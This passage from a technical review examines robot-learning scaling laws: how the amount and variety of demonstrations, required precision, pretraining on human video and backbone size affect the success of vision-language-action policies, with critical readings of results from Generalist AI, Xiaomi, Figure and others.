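The main finding has held up reasonably well. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) tested it on cup stacking in simulated copies of real scenes. Adding demonstrations in a fixed set of training scenes helped at first, but the gains levelled off, while adding scenes with the number of demonstrations fixed kept improving success across 100 unseen scenes.

In the same study, the researchers collected corrective demonstrations from the policy's failed attempts after the plateau, as in DAgger, and success rose again. The plateau therefore applies to adding more of the same demonstrations, and a laboratory that cannot find new places to record can still usefully collect corrections.

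*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) extended the question from single tasks to AgiBot World, a collection of robot recordings covering 217 everyday tasks. It increased the amount of pretraining data while keeping the mix of tasks varied. The gap to a perfect score shrank as a power law in the number of demonstrations, with a correlation of −0.99 (−1 would be a perfect straight line on logarithmic axes). This is consistent with the plateau because the added demonstrations were varied.

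That correlation is less decisive than it sounds. A power law cannot include a model with no pretraining data, so the researchers placed that model on the curve by the amount of data used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a particular task. The choice is understandable, but a different one would have moved the point at the end of the curve.

### What precision costs

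Factory robots often face the opposite problem to the one in the pouring experiment. The part and the workbench are always the same, but the part has to fit exactly. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked how much more data a policy needs as the required precision increases.

The experiments used three simulated tasks: inserting a square peg into a hole, stacking narrow blocks, and rolling a ball through a target. In the peg task, the clearance between peg and hole ranged from 10 mm to 4 mm. At each clearance, the failure rate followed a power law in the number of demonstrations, but the exponent fell from 0.72 at 10 mm to 0.19 at 4 mm. Halving the failure rate therefore takes less than three times as many demonstrations at 10 mm and about 38 times as many at 4 mm.

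They then fitted a second law for the number of demonstrations N needed to reach a chosen success rate:

log N = m / (P − c) + n

P is the clearance in millimetres, and m and n are fitted constants. The important number is c, the limiting precision. As P approaches c, the fraction grows without bound and so does the amount of data. For peg insertion c was 2.35 mm. The published constants fit together if the logarithm is to base 2, and for 90% success they imply the following:

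| Clearance | Exponent for failures | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 12,000 |
| 6 mm | 0.49 | 39,000 |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 300,000 |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | nearly 30 million |

Halving the clearance from 10 mm to 5 mm multiplies the data requirement by about 130. Assembly work can require tolerances below a millimetre, where this formula has no solution because the clearance is below c.

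The larger numbers in the table are rough, since typical training sets in the study had between 200 and 2,000 demonstrations. Xu and colleagues extended the first law to estimate how many demonstrations each level of precision would need, then fitted the second law to those estimates. They also chose c to get the best fit, so the close match is less surprising than it looks. Each point came from a single training run. I trust the finding that the number of demonstrations needed rises quickly with precision much more than the figure of 30 million.

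Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised the limit, c, from 2.35 to 3.85 mm, and varying the scene less lowered it to 1.00 mm.

The most interesting change was replacing the automated demonstrator. The original made two small corrections at the hole's entrance and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm. The replacement went straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but training the policy on only its successful attempts reduced c to 1.27 mm. Xu and colleagues think the corrections had made the task harder to learn because they paired similar camera images with different movements.

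For fine assembly, better sensors and clearer demonstrations may help more than a much larger set of recordings. The policies received camera images and the arm's position but no touch data, so Brooks's objection seems strong here. It would apply equally to a larger general model with the same sensors.

Model size did matter in one case, the ball-rolling task. A small action-generating network showed no clear scaling law (R² of 0.22), while a larger one followed the law almost perfectly (R² of 0.99). Enlarging the same kind of network did not help with pouring, so a policy may need to be large enough for its task but gain little from further increases in size.

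### Using the same recordings again

If new recordings are expensive, a laboratory can train on the old ones several times. Astribot's *Mind to Hand* (2025), which describes the robotics company's Lumo-1 model, borrows a formula from language modelling for what the repeats are worth:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of unique data, R is the number of repeats, and D′ is the amount of fresh data that would have the same effect. The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. D′ then replaces the data quantity in an ordinary scaling law with a floor.

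Suppose R* is 5, a value chosen only for illustration. Five repeats make the dataset worth about 4.2 times its original size and 20 repeats about 5.9 times, with an upper limit of six times.

The formula's predictions closely matched Lumo-1's validation error on pick-and-place recordings. But the model had a fixed size, and the curves follow repeated passes over the same recordings, so they test the value of repetition and provide little evidence of how much new recordings would help. The result also covers only validation error, which has its own limitations.

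Astribot's team also altered the lighting and viewpoint of the images. A model trained only on the originals did poorly on altered validation images, and training on altered images reduced the error. Editing images is an easy way to get some of the variety that Lin and colleagues obtained by going to new places, but it can't supply new objects, such as a mug with an unfamiliar handle.

### How many demonstrations does a pretrained model need?

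The studies of pouring and precision trained a separate policy for each task. Companies hope that a VLA with broad pretraining will need only a few demonstrations of each new task. Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, tested this on six models: Physical Intelligence's π0 and its successor π0.5, and four versions of Nvidia's GR00T. They fine-tuned each on the four LIBERO task groups and ran more than 550,000 simulated trials.

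Five of the six models succeeded 97–99% of the time with all of the roughly 430 demonstrations for one group of ten tasks. With 50 demonstrations for the whole group, the same five succeeded 31–94% of the time.

π0.5 needed between two and five times fewer demonstrations than π0. On the group of longer tasks, it reached 63.5% with 25 demonstrations, while π0 reached 49.8% with 100. This is a useful comparison because the two models have the same type of backbone and action head. They differ mainly in pretraining, which for π0.5 included more varied robot data, web data and descriptions of subtasks. Better pretraining can therefore replace some demonstrations even when the backbone gets no larger.

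Newer, larger models did not always learn faster. GR00T N1.5 outperformed N1.6 and N1.7 at every tested number of demonstrations on three of the four groups, although the later versions had more pretraining data and larger action heads. The later versions were slightly ahead on the longer tasks. These are finished products that differ in many ways, so Chand and Villa Floran can't say which change caused the results.

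A larger backbone can also reduce the number of demonstrations needed, though Yu and colleagues found that this advantage generally narrowed as the number of demonstrations grew. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) found a similar pattern for pretraining in a physical ball-sorting experiment, which compared π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller policy trained from scratch. With 12 demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 16 of 40 trials, far ahead of ACT. By 100 demonstrations, ACT was ahead because π0.5 had levelled off near 70%.

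π0.5 may simply have needed longer training, so these results don't establish that pretraining stops helping. Cowling gave each type of policy a fixed number of training steps, so with more demonstrations it saw each one less often. The fine-tuning method mattered even more. π0.5 succeeded in 130 of 200 trials when Cowling trained its whole action head, but in 4 of 110 when he trained only a small set of added parameters. Testing only the second method might have made a large pretrained model seem useless for this task.

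### From a few hundred hours to company scale

These experiments can identify causes. When Lin and colleagues use the same number of demonstrations from more places and get a better policy, the added variety is very likely responsible. A company that adds data, enlarges its model and changes its training method all at once can't tell which change helped.

The drawback of these controlled studies is their small scale. If each of Lin and colleagues' 40,000 demonstrations lasted 17 seconds, the average in Cowling's study, they would total about 190 hours. Some company training runs use more than 10,000 hours. A power law measured over a few hundred hours might continue that far, or it might hit a floor that was too low to notice in the smaller experiment.

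Noise makes it harder to tell these apart. When Cowling tested the same trained policy twice in blocks of ten trials, the results differed by two successes on average. *Physical AI* notes that controlled studies are still rare and that most physical success rates come from tens or hundreds of trials, which leaves the fitted exponents uncertain.

None of these curves measures learning on the job. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing robot scaling laws mostly describe training before a robot goes to work, or extra computation during a single attempt. They do not directly describe a robot that keeps what it learns on one job and uses it to learn the next one faster. If Levine and Goldberg are right that working robots will supply most of the data, a scaling curve for this kind of learning would be the most useful one to have.

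## Company training runs on thousands to hundreds of thousands of hours

Several companies have trained robot models on at least 20,000 hours of recordings, roughly a hundred times as much as Lin and colleagues used in their pouring and mouse experiments. Their results can show whether the gains continue at that scale, although the companies choose which results to publish. Most of these recordings come from people rather than robots, because a person with a camera or a handheld gripper can record almost anywhere.

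### Prediction error over hundreds of thousands of hours

Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) presents a model trained on 270,000 hours of object handling in homes, warehouses and workplaces, with over 10,000 more added each week. Generalist AI explained in April 2026 that the base model was trained only on recordings of people wearing low-cost devices, although the 2025 announcement describes the data as coming from robots.

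To measure the effect of data, the company pretrained models on subsets of different sizes, trained them further on 16 sets of tasks, and fitted this formula to the errors:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the validation action error on a task, D is the number of recorded movement sequences used in pretraining, and D_c and α are fitted constants. The formula lets error fall toward zero as D grows, but some error will remain because people hang up the same shirt in different ways and no model can always predict which way a person will choose. This matters little when extrapolating slightly beyond the data, but Generalist AI also uses the formula to predict its error on clothes handling after a billion sequences.

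In blind comparisons on physical robots, models with more pretraining also completed more tasks after further training on only 5.6 hours of task-specific data. The highest success rates, up to 99% in some cases, came from combining full pretraining with more than 550 hours of task-specific data. Task-specific recordings were still necessary even after 270,000 hours of general experience.

Generalist AI's results also show that the ranking of pretraining datasets can depend on the error measure. It compared eight datasets by prediction error and by reverse KL divergence, which is low when the movements a model tends to produce are close to what a demonstrator did. On real-world applications, the dataset with the highest prediction error had the lowest divergence, so a company could make that dataset look like the worst or the best of the eight by publishing only one measure.

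GEN-1, GEN-0's April 2026 successor, was trained on more than 500,000 hours of data. It succeeded 99% of the time on average, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without pretraining. These figures match the averages of just three tasks for which Generalist AI gives separate results: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. Each task needed about an hour of robot data.

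Pretraining data had not quite doubled between the two models. If data alone had cut failures from 36% to 1%, the exponent would be nearly 6, while the exponents in Lin and colleagues' experiments were all below 1. Most of the gain almost certainly had other causes. The company lists many possibilities, including better algorithms, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new ways of running the model. GEN-1 is good evidence that a robot can become reliable at simple, repeated tasks, but we can learn little about scaling from it.

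Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) shows prediction error on unseen recordings still falling after more than eight months of continuous training. The company changed the model's architecture and algorithms during those months, so we again cannot tell from the curve how much of the improvement came from data.

### Rising success from a low base

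Two Chinese companies have published more useful evidence about success on physical robots. At Robbyant, Wu, Lu and colleagues trained LingBot-VLA on recordings of nine types of remotely operated two-armed robots (*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, 2026). They increased the pretraining data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours and tested the resulting models on 25 tasks. Average success was still rising at 20,000 hours, with broadly similar trends on three types of robot.

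After 130 demonstrations of each task on each type of robot, the best version of LingBot-VLA still succeeded in only about 17% of trials on the full 100-task benchmark. The same model succeeded 87–89% of the time on 50 simulated tasks. The two sets of tasks are different, but the simulated score alone would give a very misleading impression of what the model could do on real robots.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. On one type of robot, LingBot-VLA completed one task in all 15 trials and many others in none. The average can rise smoothly even if performance on some tasks doesn't improve, so a buyer who needs one particular job done needs to see the curve for that job.

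Hours of data from different robots are not interchangeable either. Wu and colleagues also tested Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, which succeeded 14% of the time on a robot that featured heavily in its pretraining data and 3–6% on the other three.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the success rates behind its curve. The electronics company Xiaomi trained its main model on more than 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings, but limited computing power meant it compared only amounts of data between 2,500 and 20,000 hours. After pretraining, every version received the same further training on robot data. Xiaomi then tested the robots on four tasks included in that robot data (storing shoes, packing bags, organising tables and tidying sofas), but in unfamiliar places and with unfamiliar objects.

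| Handheld-gripper data | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 74% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% | 47% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% | 31% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% | 25% |

The version in the first row started from Qwen3-VL, a pretrained vision-language model, and learned movement only from the robot data. It never stored the shoes. Adding 2,500 hours of recordings of people using grippers doubled its overall success, so knowledge of images and text was a poor substitute for movement data here.

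A power law with an exponent of 0.30 and no floor on the failure rate fits the last three rows to within a percentage point. Halving the failure rate would then take about ten times as much data. The same curve predicts 85% success at 100,000 hours and 92% at a million.

But a quite different curve also passes within a point of all three results. It assumes that 10% of attempts fail however much data the model has seen, and that the remaining failures shrink with an exponent of 0.43. It predicts 82% success at 100,000 hours, 87% at a million and never more than 90%. An eightfold range of data is too narrow to show whether the robot will eventually become reliable or always fail a tenth of the time. Trials of the 100,000-hour model on the same four tasks would help only slightly, since the two curves' predictions for it are just three points apart.

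The finished model also learned four new tasks from an average of less than ten hours of data each. It succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5, though each model had only ten trials per task.

### More data or a larger model?

Guo and colleagues also trained models of 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters (which they call 2B, 5B and 10B) on the same 20,000 hours. Validation action error fell as the models grew, but model size affected it less than the amount of data did. They concluded that data was the main bottleneck.

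Size looks more valuable in the physical trials, where success rose from 61% to 75% and then 79% as the models grew. The fourfold increase in size cut failures from 39% to 21%, or by nearly half, while a fourfold increase in data, from 2,500 to 10,000 hours, cut them by about a third. The trials are probably too few for a precise comparison. For instance, the three models' success rates at storing shoes were 58%, 75% and 92%, which match 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 trials.

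Both the backbone and the action head grew in this experiment, so it is not a clean test of the backbone claim. But most of the gain came with the first increase in size, when the backbone doubled and the action head grew by less than a third, which is modest evidence for the claim. *ScaleVLA* isolates the backbone better.

Results from Generalist AI's GEN-0 suggest that model size matters more when there is far more data. The company found that models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving during pretraining, which it calls ossification, while models with 6 and 7 billion continued to improve. It calls this difference a "phase transition". That seems premature, since the comparison includes no models between 1 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the change could be gradual across that range. The evidence is also limited to prediction error on a single unseen task.

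The Xiaomi and GEN-0 results are compatible if model size and data have to grow together, as Kaplan and colleagues found for language models. Twenty thousand hours may be too little data to make full use of 10 billion parameters, and a model with 1 billion parameters may be too small to make full use of 270,000 hours. If so, companies will need larger robot models as they collect more data.

This does not mean they will need larger general models. GEN-1 learned from scratch on its company's own recordings, and so did Helix 2.5, a model from the humanoid robot company Figure. Both companies are doing without a pretrained vision-language backbone, at least for now.

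### Turning human movement into robot movement

A recording of a person contains no robot commands, so developers have to create them. Handheld grippers make this fairly easy because the person holds a device similar to the robot's hand. Sensors record where the gripper went and when it opened or closed.

Guo and colleagues express each movement relative to the gripper's current position and orientation:

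action = (current pose)^(−1) × target pose

A pose is a matrix that describes position and orientation. Multiplying the target pose by the inverse of the current pose gives the target's position and orientation relative to the gripper. If a person pushes a drawer shut by moving the gripper 10 centimetres in the direction it points, the action is "10 centimetres forward", whichever way the drawer faces and however tall the person is. A robot can carry out the same command from wherever its gripper is. The developers must also define "forward" consistently for every gripper and robot in the data.

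Recordings of people don't convert fully into robot actions. They contain no commands for a robot's wheels or waist, so the training software ignores those parts of the action. A human arm can also reach positions that a robot arm cannot. Xiaomi's further training therefore used about 10,000 hours of data, most of it from robots.

That training also had to teach the model to follow ordinary commands. During pretraining, its instructions were descriptions of what changed in each short clip, and people do not talk to robots that way. Another AI model wrote the descriptions, which let the company label more than 100,000 hours in about two weeks.

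Video of bare hands is harder to convert. Software has to estimate the wrist and finger positions from the images, then find robot joint angles that produce a similar movement, a step called retargeting. Walking is easier because a command needs only forward, sideways and turning speeds. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a humanoid that learned from human video alone to turn images and instructions into these commands. This is a case of learning without robot data, but steering around a room requires much less precision than folding a towel.

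Nvidia's EgoScale (February 2026) tested finger movements by pretraining a VLA on about 20,000 hours of first-person video labelled with hand movements, then training it on a smaller set of matched human and robot recordings. Validation error fell in proportion to the logarithm of the hours, so each doubling of the hours reduced it by the same amount. Under a power law, each doubling would instead reduce the reducible error by the same fraction. The two look alike over a short range, but the logarithmic formula can't hold forever because it eventually predicts an error below zero. Models with lower error also did better on physical robots, and pretraining improved average success by 54% on a robot hand with 22 joints.

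*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (Physical Intelligence, December 2025) found that models began to benefit from human video once they had trained on a sufficiently wide range of robots, scenes and tasks. With such pretraining, adding human video nearly doubled performance in situations that appeared only in the human recordings. The researchers think varied robot data teaches a model to represent a human hand and a robot gripper in similar ways.

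This result fits Levine's remark that models well grounded in real data get more out of substitutes, but it complicates his warning that stronger models get less direct help from them. It also suggests reversing the training order used by Generalist AI and Figure, which start with recordings of people and add robot data later. Nobody has published a comparison of the two orders at the same scale.

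GEN-1.5, a specialised robot model trained on enormous amounts of movement data, follows the human-first approach and can learn short physical tasks in context. Generalist AI gave it one demonstration of each task, lasting 3 to 12 seconds and recorded with handheld grippers or by the robot itself. Without any change to its weights, the model succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten simple tasks, such as opening jars and handling zips. With about 50 demonstrations and ten small adjustments to the weights, success rose to 83%.

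Human video is also much cheaper than remote operation. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, the company had paid $15 million to contributors who had uploaded over 16 million videos, or about a dollar per video. By September 2026, Index was growing by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or roughly 2,100 years a year. At that rate it would close Goldberg's 100,000-year gap in less than 50 years, and much sooner if the rate keeps rising. This assumes that an hour of human video is worth as much as an hour of robot data, which Goldberg doubts.

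### Figure's scaling law and its critics

On 17 September 2026, Figure's chief executive Brett Adcock wrote that "the holy grail for robotics is being able to generalize". In the same thread, Adcock (2026) said the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its robots were doing tasks "without any new training". He linked to a detailed account of Helix 2.5, the model controlling the robots.

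"Without any new training" means that Figure had not trained the model on these homes or the objects in them. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, Figure had trained it on the three tasks (tidying toys, folding towels and making beds) using data from other places. The test is still useful because a household robot that needs new recordings in every customer's home would be very hard to sell.

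For the scaling law, Figure trained models on one, two, four and eight times a starting amount of Index data, keeping model size and task data fixed. It used the first three results to predict the fourth. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that the prediction missed by 0.54% of the total change in error across the four models.

In a made-up example, error falls by 10 units with the first doubling and 8 with the second, so a power law with a floor predicts a fall of 6.4 with the third. The total change would be 24.4 units, and 0.54% of that is about 0.13 units. So Figure predicted its largest run very accurately, though only one doubling ahead.

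However, this law describes prediction error. For physical success, Figure compared only two models, one pretrained on Index and one that began task training from random weights. In 420 trials, the pretrained model succeeded 237 times, or 56%, while the other succeeded about 9% of the time. Two models are too few to establish a curve, so neither the law nor this comparison can be used to predict how much Index data would produce 80% or 90% success. A model that starts from random weights is also easy to beat, so comparing Index pretraining with an ordinary vision-language backbone on the same task data would be more informative.

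To succeed, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, or fold all four towels and place them in a basket. A single safety intervention by a person counted as failure. The robot succeeded in 67% of the bed trials, 62% of the towel trials and 40% of the toy trials.

Much of the difference between towels and toys may come from the number of objects. If each object is an independent chance to fail, a 40% success rate with 14 toys implies about 94% per toy, while 62% with four towels implies about 89% per towel. By this estimate, the robot was better at handling a toy than a towel.

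Two people who run robotics companies responded critically, according to 极客公园. Tony Zhao, who led the work on action chunks and now heads Sunday Robotics, argued that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability, and that Figure's robot failed nearly half the time. Sunday's system had successfully handled 778 of 785 pieces of clothing (99.1%). At that rate, it would handle four items in a row about 96% of the time, well above Figure's 62%. The tests are not directly comparable, but the difference in the number of items explains little of the gap.

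Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon and is now developing humanoid robots, praised Figure for publishing its success rates but said they proved that imitation learning does not generalise. By his definition, a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place.

That definition combines two problems. A robot may fail because the home is unfamiliar or because the robot is unreliable everywhere. Testing Helix 2.5 where Figure recorded its task data would help tell them apart. If it also fails about 44% of the time there, unfamiliar homes are not the main problem. If it almost always succeeds there, Ensslen has a much stronger case.

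The closest published comparison suggests that reliability is a large part of the problem. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that Helix 2.5, with half as much task data, succeeded as often in 30 unfamiliar homes as its predecessor did at a single site where Figure had collected data. The comparison is not decisive because the predecessor was a different model. Still, "does not generalise" is too strong for a robot whose success rate in new homes rose from 9% to 56%.

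### What outsiders can check

None of the published data comparisons in the table covers even one tenfold increase, far less than the early language-model studies did.

| Model | Source of the pretraining data | Range of data compared | What improved across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA | Remotely operated robots | 3,000 to 20,000 hours | Physical success |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | People with handheld grippers | 2,500 to 20,000 hours | Prediction error and physical success |
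| Helix 2.5 | Video of people | Eightfold | Prediction error |

The physical results deserve more weight than the error curves because a policy with lower error can do worse on a robot, as Cowling found. At two companies with different robots and kinds of data, more pretraining brought more success in physical trials, and success had not plateaued at either company by 20,000 hours. This supports part of the robot-data claim reasonably well. However, the results do not show that success is predictable far beyond the data, and the competing fits to Xiaomi's results are a good reason to doubt that it is.

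Outsiders can't repeat these experiments because the recordings are private. Robbyant has released its code, its base model and the data from its benchmark, and Xiaomi has promised to release code and trained models. These releases let other laboratories test the finished models, but not train on half the pretraining data to see whether they get the same curve.

Each company also picks its own tasks, robots and rules for success, so Xiaomi's 75% and Figure's 56% cannot be ranked against each other. Xiaomi's robots tried four tasks, while Robbyant's full benchmark had 100. Xiaomi's model succeeded only about 14% of the time on RoboDojo, a varied set of simulated tasks that includes precise work and memory tests.

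The companies have strong financial reasons to publish smooth curves. A scaling law gives investors reason to expect that more money will reliably buy a better robot, and a company whose curve had flattened would have little reason to announce it. Two months after GEN-1, Generalist AI raised $400 million at a valuation of $2 billion (Dotson, 2026, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*). Figure, valued at $39 billion, has initially committed $3.5 billion to computing power. Figure's critics also have interests of their own, since Zhao is developing a rival household robot and Ensslen is building humanoids.

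## Experiments that change the size of the vision-language model

RT-2 was an early test of the backbone claim, in 2023. Brohan and colleagues built versions with 5 billion and 55 billion parameters from one family of vision-language models, PaLI-X, and tested them on a physical robot with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. The small version succeeded 44% of the time on average and the large one 63%, so an elevenfold increase in size cut failures from 56% to 37%. If failures follow a power law with no floor, the exponent is about 0.17, and halving failures takes a model 55 times larger. Sartor and Thompson's median exponent for the size of robot models was almost the same (0.18), but RT-2's two sizes are too few to establish a curve.

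Both versions kept training on web images and text while they learned from robot demonstrations. Versions that learned only from the demonstrations at that stage scored 42% and 52%, so the larger model's lead shrank by nearly half. Brohan and colleagues think the web data kept the models from forgetting what they already knew. A version they built on the 12-billion-parameter PaLM-E did about as well on average as the 55-billion-parameter one, so even in 2023 the choice of model family seemed to matter as well as size.

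### Why robot models got smaller

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes an openly released model with 7 billion parameters. Across 29 tasks, it scored 16.5 percentage points higher than RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 trained on data from many robots.

OpenVLA was trained on 970,000 robot recordings, compared with 350,000 for RT-2-X. Its developers also removed commands that told the robot not to move, which may have helped a good deal, since idle seconds had left Cowling's arm motionless. OpenVLA combined two image networks, one of them better at spatial detail. On one robot, RT-2-X did better in tests of unfamiliar objects, instructions and concepts from the web, as one would expect from its larger web-trained backbone. OpenVLA did as well or better on the other kinds of test. The two models differed in too many ways for us to isolate the effect of size, but RT-2-X's 48 billion extra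 parameters clearly did not make up for its weaker robot data.

Speed was another reason to use a smaller model. The 55-billion-parameter RT-2 was too big for a robot's own computer, so it ran in a data centre and sent one to three commands a second over the network. The 5-billion-parameter version sent about five.

An attempt to save memory in OpenVLA showed by accident how much slowness can hurt a model's performance. Storing the model's parameters with 8 bits each instead of 16 slowed it to 1.2 commands a second on one type of chip, and success fell from 71% to 58%. With 4 bits, it ran at three commands a second, and success rose back to 72%. The 8-bit and 4-bit versions predicted recorded actions about equally well, so the slowness almost certainly caused the drop.

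Most later VLAs kept backbones of a few billion parameters, such as the 3 billion in π0 and the 2 billion in Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. *OpenVLA* lists the effect of backbone size among the questions its developers lacked the computing power to study.

### Benchmarks that can hide the effect of size

LIBERO, the most widely used benchmark for VLAs, has four groups of ten tasks. Spatial varies the layout, Object varies the object to pick up, Goal varies the instruction, and Long has tasks with several steps. Researchers usually train on 50 demonstrations per task.

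A model can do well on LIBERO by memorising. As Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), the test tasks are the training tasks with barely visible shifts in the objects' starting positions. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, a model told to pick up the salad dressing grasped the soup. It also made nearly the same movements when given a random string of letters as the instruction.

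*PredVLA* (2026) reports a policy with 675,732 parameters that averages 75% on LIBERO, while the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA scored 76.5%. The two differed in training and test conditions. Still, LIBERO is a poor test of the benefits of size, because a model about 10,000 times smaller scores nearly as well.

Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO. It changes the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. For example, it changes the surroundings by moving a task to a living-room table (*RageVLA*, 2026). Models that had scored above 90% on LIBERO failed almost completely when objects moved or the task changed slightly.

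A high score can also hide large differences between models. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), the VLAs X-VLA and π0.5 both succeed on about 98% of LIBERO's standard Object tests. When objects are placed outside the standard positions, X-VLA succeeds 22% of the time and π0.5 succeeds 89.5% of the time.

RoboCasa is a harder benchmark. A simulated arm does 24 kitchen tasks, and researchers can test it in kitchens that are not in the training data.

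### Does a better vision-language model make a better policy?

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared nine vision-language models with 1.7 billion to 31 billion parameters. They attached the same simple action head to each model, increasing its parameter count by less than 1%, and trained the whole policy, including the vision-language model, on the same robot data.

They tested the policies on LIBERO's Long group and in two other simulators. In Calvin, a policy must follow five instructions in a row in a scene that looks different from its training scenes. In SimplerEnv, a policy trained on recordings of a physical robot is tested in a simulated copy of the robot's surroundings. The table shows the smallest model and the four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

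| Backbone | Parameters | Calvin (tasks out of 5) | SimplerEnv | LIBERO Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60% | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49% | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL | 4.4 billion | 3.94 | 56% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58% | 46% |
| Qwen3-VL | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 45% | 47% |

The smallest Qwen3-VL did best in its family on two of the three benchmarks, and the even smaller Kosmos-2 had the highest SimplerEnv score of the nine models. Each SimplerEnv score comes from 96 trials and has a margin of error of about ten points, so much of the variation in those scores could be noise. But if size helped reliably, a fifteenfold increase should have made some visible difference.

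The models' general ability, measured by their scores on answering questions about images, predicted their Calvin results well but had no apparent relation to their results on SimplerEnv or LIBERO. Zhang and colleagues also trained some of the models in skills that ought to help a robot, such as pointing at locations, judging distances and answering questions about robot recordings. One model improved by 60% on a robot question-answering test, but none of the resulting policies beat the policy built on the original model on Calvin.

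The main weakness was the vision encoder, the part of the backbone that processes images. When Zhang and colleagues froze it in a 7-billion-parameter model, SimplerEnv success fell from 47% to 26%, while a fully trained 3-billion-parameter model reached 48%. The gap between real and simulated images can't fully explain the drop, because letting another model's encoder learn from real images of robots at work before freezing it raised success from 28% to 46%. The visual features that help a model describe a scene apparently differ from those it needs to control an arm.

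Robots still benefit a lot from pretrained backbones. In *StarVLA-α*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for several simulated robots. On 24 tabletop tasks with a humanoid, it succeeded 29% of the time when the backbone started from random weights, 54% when it started from Qwen2.5-VL and 57% when it started from the newer Qwen3-VL.

Larger models did better here too. Moving from the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to the 4-billion version raised success from 51% to 57% on the humanoid and from 52% to 70% on one of the SimplerEnv robots. The 8-billion version added only about a point on each. A policy that has to control several robots probably needs more capacity than one trained for a single benchmark, which may be why the first increase helped so much. The number of examples in each training step mattered more than model size, and raising it from 64 to 1,024 lifted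 success on the humanoid from 40% to 59%.

Other simulated comparisons from 2026 also suggest that training matters more than size at this scale. In *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* (2026), success on LIBERO barely changed between 2 and 8 billion parameters, but the smallest model outperformed the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model after learning to assess possible grasps. *LiLa-WAM* (2026) reports 61% success with a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model and 70% with an image-only network less than a quarter of the size.

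Results on physical robots are more mixed. In *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026), larger backbones were not consistently better, and only one of the three tested, PaliGemma 2, ever folded a shirt. *InternVLA-A1* (2026) reports that success on ten physical tasks rose from 65% with 2 billion parameters to 75% with 3 billion. That gain is surprisingly large for such a small increase in size, so the extra parameters may not be the only cause. Xiaomi's robots also improved when the company doubled the size of the backbone, although it slightly enlarged the action head at the same time.

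### A 552-billion-parameter backbone

Yu and colleagues extended the range of model sizes much further with ScaleVLA in November 2026. Because GPT-6 Astra could control robots, they suspected that the largest general models already contain knowledge a robot policy could use.

ScaleVLA feeds camera images and an instruction into DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general vision-language model. It runs the first 20 layers of the model's language part, which encode the input, and skips the other 20, which the model would need to write text. An action head takes the encoded features and the robot's state and produces an action chunk.

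To train the action head, the researchers mix a demonstrated chunk with random noise:

mixed chunk = (1 − t) × noise + t × demonstrated chunk

They pick t at random between 0 and 1 and train the action head to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration, which is the demonstrated chunk minus the noise. On the robot, the action head starts from pure noise and takes four steps, each in the direction it predicts.

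The researchers trained only the action side and kept the backbone frozen, so they could compute the backbone's features once and reuse them throughout training. They repeated the experiment with five smaller backbones from the Qwen3-VL family and Cosmos-Reason2, Nvidia's family of models for physical reasoning. The action head started from the same random weights each time.

The table gives average success rates. In DexJoCo, the benchmark in the last column, two simulated robot hands do five tasks, including unlocking a tablet and moving the discs of a Tower of Hanoi.

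| Backbone | LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO | RoboCasa, 100 demonstrations per task | DexJoCo, varied objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 91.2% | 29.3% | 45.2% | 31.9% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2 billion | 90.7% | 23.3% | 42.8% | 37.1% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 8 billion | 93.7% | 31.3% | 45.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 93.6% | 22.8% | 43.3% | 38.1% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 32 billion | 94.0% | 30.1% | no result | no result |
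| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 552 billion | 96.1% | 45.1% | 54.9% | 42.1% |

The largest backbone has the best average on every benchmark. On LIBERO-PRO, it is about 14 points ahead of the next best, a big difference on a test that most policies fail.

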